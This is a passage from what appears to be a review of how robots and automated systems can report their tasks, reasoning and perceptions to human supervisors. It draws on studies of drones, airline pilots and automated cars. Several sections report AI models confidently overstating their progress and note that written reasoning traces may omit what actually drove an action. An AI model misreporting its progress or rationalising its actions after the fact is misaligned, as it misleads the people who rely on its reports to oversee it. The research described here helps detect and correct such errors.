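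Even an accurate estimate does not guarantee good predictions. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed 101 people in an online study videos of robot arms doing kitchen chores. Before each video, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated chance of success, its most likely way of failing, its success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed at that task. The "estimates" were the measured results for the task in question, so they were as accurate as such figures can be.

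Large majorities of participants called all four kinds of information useful, and 84% said so of the success rate on a similar task. Yet only the robot's own estimate significantly improved their predictions of whether it would succeed, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred predictions from how confident people said they were and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. Still, the results show that asking operators which information they find useful is a poor way to find out which information helps them.

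### When the machine misjudges itself

The discussion so far assumes that the machine's report is roughly true. A machine that misjudges its progress or competence will mislead its operator, and the more precise and confident the report looks, the less reason the operator has to check it. This is the main weakness of the task model, and recent tests suggest it is serious.

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini, control a simulated figure doing household tasks. At each turn, the model received an image and a written description of its surroundings. It reported which requirements of the task it had met and whether its last action had helped, and predicted whether it would finish, giving its confidence in each answer. The researchers sometimes interfered without telling the model, for example by making the figure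 drop what it was holding or stop short of its destination. They compared the model's reports with the simulation's actual state.

All eight models overestimated their progress, and the overestimates grew as the task went on. In the late stage, their estimates of the completed share were 10.6 to 22 percentage points too high. The researchers suggest that judging progress is easy at first, when the model has completed almost nothing, and harder later, when it has to verify which requirements it has met and whether the earlier ones still hold. An error of this kind does the most harm in the late stage, when a supervisor has to decide whether to end a search.

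The models were good at recognising real progress but often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. In a task that called for bread, one model picked up an aubergine, ate it, and reported progress after each action with at least 96% confidence. The models also missed setbacks. One correctly reported that it had picked up a mop, but when the researchers' interference made it drop the mop, it reported no change with 99% confidence. When a model wrongly reported progress, it usually also became more confident that it would finish the whole task.

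Confidence figures would still be useful if they matched how often the models were right. Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch with expected calibration error. They sorted reports into ten bands by stated confidence, then averaged the gaps between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each band, weighting each band by its number of reports. For example, if 60 of 100 reports have 95% confidence but are right 75% of the time, and the other 40 have 65% confidence but are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points. For forecasts made before the task began, the models' errors ranged from 14 to 55 points.

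A simple correction sharply reduced the errors for those same forecasts, to between 7 and 13 points. The researchers fitted a curve for each model that converted its stated confidence into a more realistic figure. But such a curve can't be used to identify which reports are wrong. When Gemini judged whether its last action had helped, for example, its confidence was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones. After the correction, all its confidence figures fell into a single band that matched its average accuracy, and its calibration error dropped to 0.03 points, the lowest in the study. An operator could learn from the corrected figures how often Gemini was right on average, but almost nothing about whether to believe a particular report.

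Most of the other models did better at this. For judgments of current progress, the best model gave higher confidence to a correct report than to a wrong one about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and colleagues recommend against showing operators the raw confidence figures, which could lead them to trust the machine too much. They would instead use the corrected figures to decide when the machine should check again or ask a person to step in. The tests were simulated, with a fixed menu of actions and one image per turn. A real drone might do better because it has continuous video, or worse because its sensors are noisier.

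A separate monitor can watch the robot, so that the robot need not judge itself. One such monitor, *RAFAIL* (2026), tracks task-relevant relationships between objects, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. In three tasks with real robots, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best rival method tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successes it does not flag.

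A monitor with this score can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are uncommon. If both rates are 73.4% and a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the monitor will catch about 73 of the failures but also raise about 239 false alarms during the 900 successes. Fewer than one alarm in four will be real, and the operator will probably start to ignore them.

Different signals also detect different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) monitors robots driven by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One of its two signals works well when the robot makes fast, jerky motions in an unfamiliar situation. The other is better at detecting a robot that keeps repeating a failed action, like a drone stuck in its check for signs of life. Only the combination was reliable across all the tasks, and it required little extra computing.

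Detecting a failure is useful only if someone can do something about it. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates a monitor together with the intervention its alarm triggers. The method restores a robot to a saved moment and measures whether intervening from there reduces the resources needed to complete the task. By that standard, a monitor that correctly predicts that a drone will fail to find signs of life is of little use if the supervisor's only response is to call the drone home, because no one would have checked the person on the ground.

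## How the machine decides: its reasoning and data

A drone can report its current step, progress and detection rate accurately and still be searching the wrong place. To catch that mistake, the supervisor has to know how the drone chose where to search. Lyons's analytical model covers this knowledge, which in practice includes the data a machine uses, how it combines them, what it optimises for and which constraints it operates under.

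Lyons expected this information to help most when the right course of action is uncertain. In his example, a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to work out where emergencies are likely. If a supervisor knows this and learns that the ground sensors are compromised, they can discount the robot's choice and take over more of the navigation.

Some invented figures show what the supervisor would need to know. Suppose the drone compares two areas, each with a 10% chance of an emergency before any data arrive, or odds of 1 to 9. For each source it calculates a ratio: how many times likelier the reading is if there is an emergency than if there isn't. If the two sources make unrelated errors, the drone can multiply:

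odds after the data = odds before × satellite ratio × ground ratio.

| Area | Satellite ratio | Ground ratio | Chance of an emergency, both sources | Chance, satellite only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 10 | 69% | 18% |
| South | 6 | 2 | 57% | 40% |

The drone flies north because its ground sensors favour that route, although its satellite images favour going south. If the ground sensors are compromised, it should go south. But if the satellite images had also favoured north, discarding the ground data would not have changed the choice. So the supervisor needs to know how much each source contributed, as well as which sources the drone used.

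Objectives and constraints matter for a similar reason. With the same data, a drone that minimises flying time may choose a different area from one that maximises the chance of finding someone. A rule that it must keep enough battery for the return flight may exclude the most promising area. A supervisor who doesn't know about the battery rule could take the drone's choice as evidence that the excluded area is empty.

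### Knowing the method and knowing the reason

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, use the term global explanation for the logic of an algorithm as a whole and local explanation for the logic behind a specific output. For example, "The drone combines satellite and ground data" is a global explanation, while "The drone went north because of a strong ground reading" is a local one.

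Lyons was mainly thinking of the method. He called the analytical model "very much a knowledge-based component" and expected operators to learn it in training, as they would the machine's purpose. This is feasible because the method seldom changes during a mission. But Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) point out in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, a report prepared for Lyons's laboratory, that even trained airline pilots still puzzle over why their flight management systems do what they do.

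Local reasons can fill that gap, but they can't replace knowledge of the method. A reason lists what the machine considered, but an operator often needs to know what it left out. If the drone never uses reports from local residents, an explanation of a particular flight probably won't mention those reports.

Ways of showing a machine's reasoning differ in how closely the account is tied to the decision. Some accounts record the process that produced the action, while others are descriptions that software writes afterwards, which may be plausible but untrue.

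### Watching a plan run

What an operator sees can match a robot's reasoning most closely when the robot follows an explicit plan. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) define transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision-making. They object to designs that alert people only when the robot detects its own unexpected behaviour, because the robot may not detect it. Their software, ABOD3, draws the robot's plan as a tree and highlights each part as the robot executes it.

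In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested the display with R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. R5's plan has six "drives", or possible goals, each with a priority and a condition that activates it. For example, R5 roams by default, but backs away if its sensors detect a nearby obstacle, and stops and signals for help if its motors draw too much current. The priority of the sleep drive, which saves the battery, rises with time. A higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower one at any moment.

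The planning software reports when each element of the plan starts, succeeds or fails, and ABOD3 displays those reports. The information therefore comes directly from the process that selects the action, but it can still mislead people about the world. R5 detects people by their heat, so an animal can activate the "Detect Human" drive. The display would correctly show that this drive was in control, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that the robot had found a person.

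In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and about half of them also saw the plan display. They then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which video each person had seen scored the answers from 0 to 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. In the second experiment, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, and the averages were 1.89 and 3.52.

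These are large improvements for people who had no training and no explanation of the display. At the science centre, the researchers switched the display on and off for periods of the day instead of assigning visitors at random, but the video experiment used matched groups and gave almost the same result.

Even so, viewers with the display scored little more than half the available points. Some people with science degrees still invented elaborate purposes for R5. One suspected it was mapping the area so it could throw something into a bucket. When the researchers asked visitors why the robot sometimes stopped with all its lights off, only six correctly said it was sleeping.

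People's belief that they understood the robot was also a poor guide to how much they understood. At the science centre, 89% of the visitors who saw the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50% of those who did not see it. In the video experiment, 68% of the people without the display said they understood, although their average score was under a third of the maximum.

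R5 has only six drives, and the researchers hid the lower levels of the plan to keep the display readable. Theodorou and colleagues note that a robot of this kind may call on elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, so they prefer a graph to speech. They also want users to be able to choose the level of detail. A developer looking for a bug needs the sensor reading that triggered an action, while a supervisor may need only the active drive.

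### Answers built from the robot's own rules

*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes robots that can answer when a supervisor asks why they refused an order. Their control software, DIARC, checks whether the speaker has the authority to give each instruction, whether the robot can carry it out, whether the robot has an obligation or permission to do so, and whether the action would break a norm such as safety.

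In one demonstration, a person asks a robot for a mug. The robot's database contains the fact that the mug belongs to someone called Ravenna, and a rule that amounts to this:

X belongs to Y, and Y has not given permission to use X → using X is improper.

The robot may hand over an object only if using it is proper, so the rule blocks the action. The software then turns the rule's conditions into a sentence, and the robot replies that it should not hand over the mug "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission".

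The robot composes the sentence after deciding, but it uses the same facts and rule that produced the refusal. The answer is therefore accurate, and it is also useful because it identifies a condition that someone could change. If Ravenna gives permission, this rule will no longer block the request.

The software deliberately keeps the robot's answers short by giving only the most important reason. When a person tells the robot to walk backwards, it replies that it has no rear sensors. It doesn't add that it could also have moved if it had believed another source that the area was safe. When the person then says the area is safe, they learn that the robot doesn't accept this because it doesn't trust them.

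A faithful answer can also mislead when the robot's knowledge is incomplete. In another demonstration, a person teaches a wheeled robot the steps of a squat. The robot then refuses to perform one because it does "not know how to crouch down". This accurately reports what is missing from its database, but the actual obstacle is that the robot has no legs. A person who took the answer literally might try to teach it to crouch.

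Scheutz and colleagues demonstrated the four kinds of refusal on real robots but did not test whether the answers helped people make better decisions. Their examples show that a robot can accurately explain its reasoning, provided its designers have written the relevant facts and rules in a form the software can inspect.

### Weights and rules for a learned model

Machine learning makes this harder because the designers do not write the rules. A random forest, for instance, combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of tests set during training. A single small tree can serve as its own explanation, but any explanation of thousands of trees that is short enough to read is a summary and may omit tests that affected the result.

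Two common summaries of a machine's reasoning are feature weights, which show how much each input contributed, and decision rules, such as "if the pressure is below this threshold, the pump is failing". Rajabiyazdi and colleagues tested both with a maintenance aid for hydraulic equipment, which estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed.

Their original model was a random forest with 68 features and thousands of trees, which was too complex for a controlled experiment. The researchers therefore chose five features for each component and set the weights themselves, using engineering principles. The aid calculated the chance of each state as a weighted average:

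P(state) = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>5</sub>p<sub>5</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of that state suggested by feature i, and the weights w<sub>i</sub> add up to one. The displayed weights therefore described the simplified calculation well, but they did not explain the original forest.

Wrong weights can change an aid's conclusion. Suppose five features suggest failure probabilities of 95%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the aid weights them 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. It estimates a 52% chance of failure. If the first reading is unreliable and should have had the lowest weight, swapping its weight with the last feature's lowers the estimate to about 30%, and failure is no longer the most likely state. A person who can see the weights might notice the error.

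The researchers built in errors of this kind. Each of 24 chemical engineering students judged 48 cases, and the aid was wrong in eight of them, four times because it used the wrong features and four times because it weighted the features wrongly. In blocks of 12 cases, the students saw explanations that showed weights, rules, both or neither. The explanations had no significant effect on whether the students estimated the state correctly, accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. They also had no significant effect on trust, confidence, workload or response time.

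This result seriously challenges the analytical model, because the displays contained the information needed to catch the errors and the students had relevant training. However, the students had also learned to work out the answer themselves from the sensor graphs, so they may have had little need for the aid's reasons. A supervisor of several drones could not redo each calculation.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Each student saw only two wrong estimates per display. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with weights as without them, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the weights could do substantial harm or bring a large benefit. Rajabiyazdi's later meta-analysis of ten studies also did not establish an average improvement in task performance.

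One alternative is to use a model that people can read directly. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, for example, compares learning classifier systems, which learn sets of if-then rules, with neural networks for choosing an alternate airport. If the rules determine the choice, the machine does not need a second program to approximate its reasoning, but people may still struggle to follow hundreds of interacting rules.

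### Reasoning written by a language model

Robots driven by language models can produce explanations that are much easier to read. Some write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they choose an action. The search-and-rescue drone might write, "The satellite images show smoke in the north, so I will search there first." Such a trace appears to record how the robot made its decision, but it does not always do so.

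The difficulty is that the model does not have to base its action only on what it has written. If x stands for the inputs, r for the written reasoning and a for the action, the chance of an action is

P(a | x) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r | x) × P(a | x, r).

The last term contains both x and r, so the action can depend on the written reasoning and also directly on the images and sensor readings, through calculations that never appear in the text. The trace does not explain the action if the action would be the same whatever the text said. If the action depended on the text alone, the trace would contain everything that determined the choice at that stage, but not why the model wrote that text.

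Engineers can test this by editing the trace, changing "north" to "south", and letting the model continue. If the drone still flies north in 85 of 100 such trials (an invented figure), the sentence probably had little influence. But the model may also have corrected the edit because it contradicted the images, so the test can underestimate the text's influence.

A second intervention changes the data but not the trace. Engineers could take 100 decisions in which the trace mentions only satellite images, remove the ground-sensor readings and keep the original trace. If the drone changes course in 30 of them, the ground data mattered in those cases and the trace omitted it. That omission would defeat the purpose of Lyons's example, because a supervisor who knew that the ground sensors were compromised would read about smoke in the satellite images and see no reason to intervene.

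An explanation that the model writes only after acting is even less reliable as an account of why it acted, because the explanation cannot have caused the action. The model may reconstruct the reason correctly from its records, or it may produce whatever reason best fits what happened. Scheutz and colleagues warn that systems without access to their own workings could be "outright 'deceptive'" when they rationalise their behaviour like this. Their warning is about neural networks in general, and having the model reason before it acts only partly addresses it.

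A written trace can also cover only part of a robot's behaviour. A robot that adjusts its motors many times a second can't write a sentence before each adjustment. A drone might write out its reason for searching the north first, while a separate learned controller steers it around trees without writing anything. A supervisor who wants to know why the drone swerved would then need other evidence, such as the obstacle readings from that moment.

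The display would help operators supervise the robot if it distinguished reasoning text written before an action from text written afterwards. Engineers could also report how often editing the reasoning trace changed the action in tests. Without such tests, it is best to treat the trace as a possible explanation and check it against the data.

### What pilots did with a planner's reasons

The most realistic evidence on whether reasons help comes from airline pilots. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends airports, runways and routes when a flight can't continue as planned. It estimates the risks of the route, approach and landing from data such as weather, terrain, wind and runway length, then ranks the options. In an earlier simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather, and those who made poor choices of this kind tended to crash. Seeing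 the planner's reasons might have corrected that habit.

Ho and colleagues had 12 commercial pilots work through six diversions on a computer, with no time limit. The display had three versions. The basic one gave the facts about each option. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt. The third also gave ratings and short reasons for the route, approach and runway, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. These reasons summarized the planner's calculation, since they were based on its own risk figures.

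Trust rose with the amount of explanation, although only the difference between the basic display and the one with reasons was statistically significant. The pilots' safety ratings also moved closer to the planner's. All 12 preferred the version with reasons, and one said it helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed.

In a follow-up study, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues made the task more like an emergency. Twelve pilots each acted as a ground operator who had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure. A newer tool, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, used the same underlying method to recommend a runway for each aircraft. The pilots again saw the recommendation alone, with its chance of success, or with both its chance of success and the reasons for it.

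This time the researchers recorded what the pilots did. Pilots looked up the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time when they saw the recommendation alone, and 28% to 44% of the time when they also saw the added information. Trust rose with the added information. Agreement with the planner was high throughout, and transparency had no statistically significant effect on it, although the abstract lists higher agreement as a finding.

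Most of the change seems to have come from the single number. Pilots checked about as often with the number alone as with the number and the reasons, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the written reasons played little or no part in decisions to check. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested a better way for the planner to make decisions, but it was effectively the way the planner already worked, so he had apparently used its reasons without learning how it made decisions.

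Contrast between the displays may also explain part of the rise in trust. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), a separate analysis of the same experiment, found that pilots trusted the basic version less when they used it after a richer one. Some may have rated it lower because it no longer showed them information they had seen before.

### Reasons under time pressure

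Knowing the chance of success helped busy pilots decide where to spend their time. When the planner reported a low risk, they looked at alternatives for 37% or 38% of the aircraft, compared with 74% when they had no risk figure. When it reported a high risk, they looked at alternatives for 76% to 78%, about as often as without the figure. They apparently believed the planner's estimate of the risk but did not assume that its plan was the best available.

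Reasons take longer to read than numbers, and an operator with six aircraft may not have the time. But brief reasons may still help in an emergency. In *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*, pilots had to evaluate emergency flight plans quickly, and including the rationale for critical actions improved some aspects of their reasoning about the plans.

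Scheutz and colleagues also note that a robot may have to answer before it has had time to work through all the possible consequences of an order. They recommend that it tell the person when this happens. For a supervisor, "I have not checked the return route" could be more useful than a polished explanation for its choice of outward route.

Pilots may not want to assess a machine's reliability during an emergency. In the study *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022), they demanded a guarantee that a decision aid was trustworthy and refused to calibrate their trust at that moment. This supports Lyons's emphasis on training. An operator who already knows which data a planner uses can respond immediately to a compromised sensor, without first working out the planner's method from an on-screen explanation.

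### When a good reason supports a bad choice

Less checking saves time if the advice is good. In Sadler and colleagues' experiment, the recommended runway was always the best available by the planner's own risk estimate, so pilots who accepted it without checking lost nothing by that measure. The experiment therefore can't show whether pilots would have caught a bad recommendation, which is when checking matters most.

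In three of Ho and colleagues' six scenarios, the pilots had important information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger needed urgent medical care, but the planner had no data about passengers and did not factor in medical facilities, so the airport it rated best was not the best one for that flight.

The researchers compared the pilots' rankings of the airports with the planner's. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

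| What the pilots saw | Planner had the same information | Planner lacked key information |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Facts and chance of success | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Facts, chance of success and reasons | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The planner's ranking was inappropriate in the right-hand column, so agreement should have stayed low, but it rose when the pilots saw the reasons. Ho and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too convincing. However, the increase was not statistically significant, and differences between the scenarios could also have caused it. The study had only 12 pilots, so this possible risk deserves a larger test.

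An explanation such as "The crosswind is low and the runway is long" can be true and still support the wrong airport for a sick passenger. A pilot who checks each statement will find no mistake, because the problem lies in a fact that the explanation leaves out. Well-presented facts may draw the pilot's attention away from the missing one.

More agreement can therefore help or harm, depending on which advice people accept. Suppose a planner is right in 90 of 100 cases, and giving reasons raises pilots' acceptance of its advice from 70% to 90%, whether the advice is right or wrong. The pilots will accept 18 more good recommendations and 2 more bad ones. If the harm from accepting a bad recommendation is more than nine times the benefit of accepting a good one, the reasons have made matters worse. Reasons are clearly useful only if they raise acceptance of good advice without also raising acceptance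 of bad advice.

Designers could make that more likely by showing what a recommendation leaves out. In the medical scenario, pilots who saw the line "Passengers' condition and medical facilities not considered" would have known where their own knowledge should override the planner's recommendation. The designers know which data the planner never uses, so they could write that line in advance, and a pilot could read it in a few seconds.

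## What the machine perceives: surroundings, limits and time

A drone's choice of where to search depends on what its sensors pick up, which the environment model covers. Lyons wanted robots to be able to tell people about the terrain, weather, possible threats and time constraints. He thought this would give operators "a glimpse of what the robot is experiencing" and would help them most if the robot could also report how these conditions limited it.

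Information about environmental limits overlaps with the capability estimates in the task model, but it adds the cause. A supervisor who knows that the drone finds half of victims can discount its reports, but if they also know that fog is the reason, they can wait for it to lift or send the drone to the clear side of the valley first.

### What an unmarked patch of ground can mean

Suppose the search-and-rescue drone sends back live video of a hillside, and its software draws a box around each person it detects. A meadow, a gully and a pine wood all look equally empty on the screen because none of them has a box. Nobody is in the meadow, but in the gully the software has missed someone in grey clothes lying among grey rocks, and in the wood the camera can't see through the branches.

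The supervisor therefore needs to distinguish what is there, what the drone has detected and what it could not have detected. The drone can display its detections and can often work out where detection was impossible. It can't mark the person in the gully, because it hasn't detected them. But if the display shaded the pine wood grey to show that the drone could not detect people there, the supervisor would at least know to send a ground team.

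Some displays also leave out things that the machine has detected. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) proposed a display for automated cars that colours objects by the priority the car gives them. A child crossing just ahead scores 10, and a vehicle within 20 metres scores 6. To reduce clutter, the display hides anything that scores below 5, including vehicles further away. A passenger who doesn't know this rule could easily think the car has failed to detect a vehicle that it is tracking.

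### A drone that climbs to avoid a threat

In Lyons's example, hostilities force a robot to fly higher, where its sensors work less well. If the robot reports this, its human teammates can adjust their trust in it. But "sensors less effective" is too vague a report, because the teammates can't tell whether to discount the robot's results slightly or ignore them.

Some invented figures show how much altitude can matter. Suppose the drone's camera points straight down, and each pixel covers 3 cm of ground from a height of 60 metres. With the same lens, the width of ground per pixel grows in proportion to height:

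ground per pixel = 3 cm × (height ÷ 60 m).

At 240 metres, each pixel covers 12 cm, so a person 50 cm wide spans about 4 pixels instead of about 17. The person's length in pixels falls by the same factor, so someone lying on the ground covers a sixteenth as many pixels as before.

Suppose the detection software needs a person to be at least 10 pixels wide. It can then find people only when each pixel covers 5 cm or less, so the drone can fly no higher than 100 metres. At 240 metres, the smallest thing the software can detect is 120 cm wide. It might still find a car or a tent, but it would miss a person of ordinary width.

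Meanwhile, the drone's progress would appear to improve. From 240 metres, the camera covers a strip of ground four times as wide, so at the same speed the drone photographs the area four times as fast. If the display showed only the share of the area photographed and the number of people found, this would look like a quick search of empty ground.

A more useful message would say, "Climbed to 240 m at 14:10 to avoid gunfire. Cannot detect people from this height. Vehicles still detectable. Ground covered since 14:10 needs another search." The supervisor then knows why the drone climbed, which results to ignore and what work remains. On the map, the drone could use solid colour for ground it searched from below 100 metres and stripes for ground it only photographed from higher up.

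Altitude is an easy limit to report because the drone can measure its height and calculate the effect. A dirty lens or thin smoke, however, may reduce detection without triggering a warning. A missing warning therefore means only that the drone has not registered a problem, so the display should not show "all clear".

### Time limits and old information

Lyons included time in the environment model because military robots may wait for long periods and then have to act quickly. Soldiers often report boredom during such waits. Robots don't get bored, but Lyons noted that they still have to adapt when demand suddenly rises or falls.

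An observation also becomes less useful to the supervisor as it ages. If the drone found a path empty at 14:00, a lost walker could be on it by 15:00. A map that still marks the path "searched" correctly records the drone's work, but the path may no longer be empty. It would help to show the supervisor when the path was last searched and how long the drone can continue before darkness or a low battery ends its search.

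In a car, the relevant times are much shorter. Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard (2015), in *Augmented Reality Interface Design for Autonomous Driving*, cite measurements of lane changes that lasted between 3.4 and 13.6 seconds. They propose that an automated car should take no more than 7 seconds to change lanes, because they assume that a longer manoeuvre is more dangerous. A driver who looks up from a book during a lane change therefore has only a few seconds to understand what the car is doing.

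### From Lyons's model to a car display

Pokam Meguia's work led to the fullest attempt to build a display from Lyons's model. Her experiment was the only one based on the model among the 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. She worked on a French project with ten academic and industrial partners to design an augmented-reality display, which places computer graphics over the driver's view of the road.

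The car in the project could drive itself under certain conditions while the driver read or wrote, but the driver had to be able to take over again. The designers therefore had to plan for two situations, one in which the driver glances up to check on the car and one in which the car signals the driver to take control. In both, the driver has been paying attention to something else and has to work out again what is happening on the road.

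Pokam Meguia told IRT SystemX, the research institute where she did the work, that she focused on lane changes because they require a car to take account of several features of its surroundings and justify its actions. Her team used cognitive work analysis, a method for identifying the information a job requires before anyone designs a screen.

The team first described what a lane-change system is for, how to judge its success, which functions it needs and which equipment performs them. They then broke the decision to change lanes into a series of questions. For example, a slow vehicle ahead might prompt the driver to consider changing lanes. The next questions concern the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, their turn signals, the road markings and the weather. The answers help determine what other drivers intend, whether the gaps are safe and whether the weather affects the manoeuvre.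 The choice between changing lanes and staying put comes only after these judgements.

From these questions, the team listed what a driver might need to know. The list included the location, type, actions and intentions of other vehicles, as well as road signs and lane width. It also included the automated car's own current action and intentions, its perception of the road, its understanding of the road rules and the time left in automated mode.

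This method makes designers less likely to forget something important, but the list depends on the scope they choose. The team considered only motorways and similar roads, partly to exclude obstacles such as pedestrians. A display based on their list would need a new analysis before anyone used it in a town.

The 2015 plan took its definition of transparency from the US Army researchers behind the SAT model and did not mention Lyons. In *Designing Human-Machine Interface for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Debernard, Chauvin and colleagues then used the lane-change case to work out what to display, how and when. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the version based on Lyons's model showed when automated mode was available, what the car was doing, why it made a manoeuvre and what it perceived.

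The designers based the content of each version of the display on four functions that a machine can take over from a person. For each function, the table gives an illustrative lane-change message and the part of Lyons's model that it fits best.

| Function | Illustrative message | Closest part of Lyons's model |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | "Vehicle detected in the left lane" | Environment |
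| Information analysis | "The gap behind is too small" | Analytical |
| Decision-making | "Waiting before changing lanes" | Task |
| Action execution | "Moving into the left lane" | Task |

### What the five displays achieved

Pokam Meguia and colleagues published their first results in 2019 as *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*. They tested five interfaces with 45 participants. The interfaces differed in how many of the four functions they displayed. The researchers measured participants' situation awareness and discomfort, and asked which interface they preferred.

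The results did not point to one best design, and the researchers said they needed to do more analysis. They concluded that an interface with no transparency failed to help people understand their surroundings. Displaying information acquisition and action execution seemed "quite necessary", while the case for displaying the other two functions was less clear. Participants preferred the interface with a high level of transparency.

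That preference is weak evidence for showing everything, since people often like information that does not improve their judgment. The findings about acquisition and execution are more useful to a designer. If a driver can see which vehicles the car has detected and what the car is doing, the driver may be able to work out the reasoning in between. For example, if the car is waiting to change lanes and shows that it has detected a vehicle close behind in the next lane, the reason for waiting is obvious.

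An earlier driving-simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, described in *Information vs situation* (2025), supports a similar conclusion. They tested spoken messages in a car that could brake by itself. People drove poorly when the message described only the action, such as "The car is braking", and better when it gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", which is information about the environment. They drove most safely when they heard both, but this also made them feel worse.

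Pokam Meguia's experiment could not test safety in this way. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that participants in both car experiments in their review only monitored the vehicle and never had to intervene. The French team had designed its display partly to help drivers take back control, so the experiment did not test one of the display's main purposes. Pokam Meguia said that Renault nevertheless used part of her work in designing the interface for its Symbioz prototype.

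### Showing what an automated car has detected

Newer experiments have also found that people like to see what a car detects, but few have tested whether this helps them notice its mistakes. Colley and colleagues had 20 people ride in a car in virtual reality while a child, a blind person and a dog crossed the road unexpectedly. They compared no display with four alternatives: a warning symbol with text, a circle around the person or animal, a band of light pointing towards it, and the colour-coded priority display.

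All four displays increased trust and perceived safety compared with no display, with hardly any significant differences between them. This suggests that telling passengers about the hazard matters more than the exact graphics. However, the simulated car detected every object within range, so more trust was always justified, and the experiment could not show whether passengers would have trusted the car less if it had missed the child.

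*Information vs situation*, from researchers at Uppsala University, varied the amount of information shown to 206 licensed drivers in an online study. Half saw a simple display with a map and the car's speed. The other half also saw the action the car recommended and the data it was processing about its own state, its surroundings and the traffic rules. Participants looked at still images of two journeys, read what was happening and chose what they would do, from letting the car drive to taking over completely.

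On the motorway journey, another car cut in dangerously and the automated car braked hard. On the suburban journey, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school that had been hidden behind trees came into view. People who saw the fuller display reported somewhat more trust and comfort, but in most scenes they did not give the car more autonomy.

The exception was when the car slowed down in the suburb, where the fuller display led people to leave more of the driving to the car, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.21. This means that if every person with the fuller display is paired with every person in the other group, the share of pairs in which the person with the fuller display gave the car more autonomy is 21 percentage points larger than the share in which the other person did.

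The result makes sense because the driver could see the dangerous car on the motorway but could not see why the car had slowed in the suburb. Information about the surroundings may therefore affect decisions most when the machine has data that the person lacks. The experiment can't establish this, since the two journeys also differed in danger, and the fuller display showed rules and recommendations as well as surroundings. The participants also imagined what they would do based on still pictures, at no risk to themselves.

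The car in the suburb was right to slow down. If it had braked for a shadow it mistook for a child, people might still have left it in control because of the same detailed display. A fair test would include false detections and missed objects, and count how often people take over when they should.

### Two operators and nine robots

Operators who share robots also need to know what their teammates have told the robots to do. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* with 18 university students, who worked in pairs and used tablets to direct nine small robots that moved objects to a goal area. If both students gave a command to the same robot, it followed the later one, so a student who missed a teammate's command could easily cancel it.

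Each pair played four eight-minute games, one with each version of the display. The first version gave no feedback. The second placed each robot's status and direction over its image in the camera view, along with the other operator's commands. The third put similar information in panels and a text log at the edges of the screen. The fourth combined the second and third.

Participants liked the combined display best and rated it highest for understanding their teammate's intentions and actions. But they found the robots' status easiest to understand when it appeared only on the robots. Panels at the edges were harder to read but caused the least frustration, perhaps because people could ignore them until needed.

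Teams' scores did not differ significantly between the displays. Teams improved from game to game, which may have hidden an effect, and nine pairs is a small sample. So the experiment supports using the combined display to keep track of a teammate, but not to get more work done.

Designers can also learn little from it about robots with poor perception. A motion-capture system tracked the robots and the objects, so the operators had unusually good information about where everything was. A team searching a forest with several drones would not have such good information. Its members would also need to see which areas each drone had been unable to search, or one supervisor might assume a teammate's unsearched area was clear.

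### When boxes draw attention away from what the machine missed

A supervisor whose eyes jump from box to box may search the rest of the picture, including the gully with the missed person, less carefully than they would without boxes. Boxes could therefore make it easier to find the people the drone has detected but harder to find everyone else.

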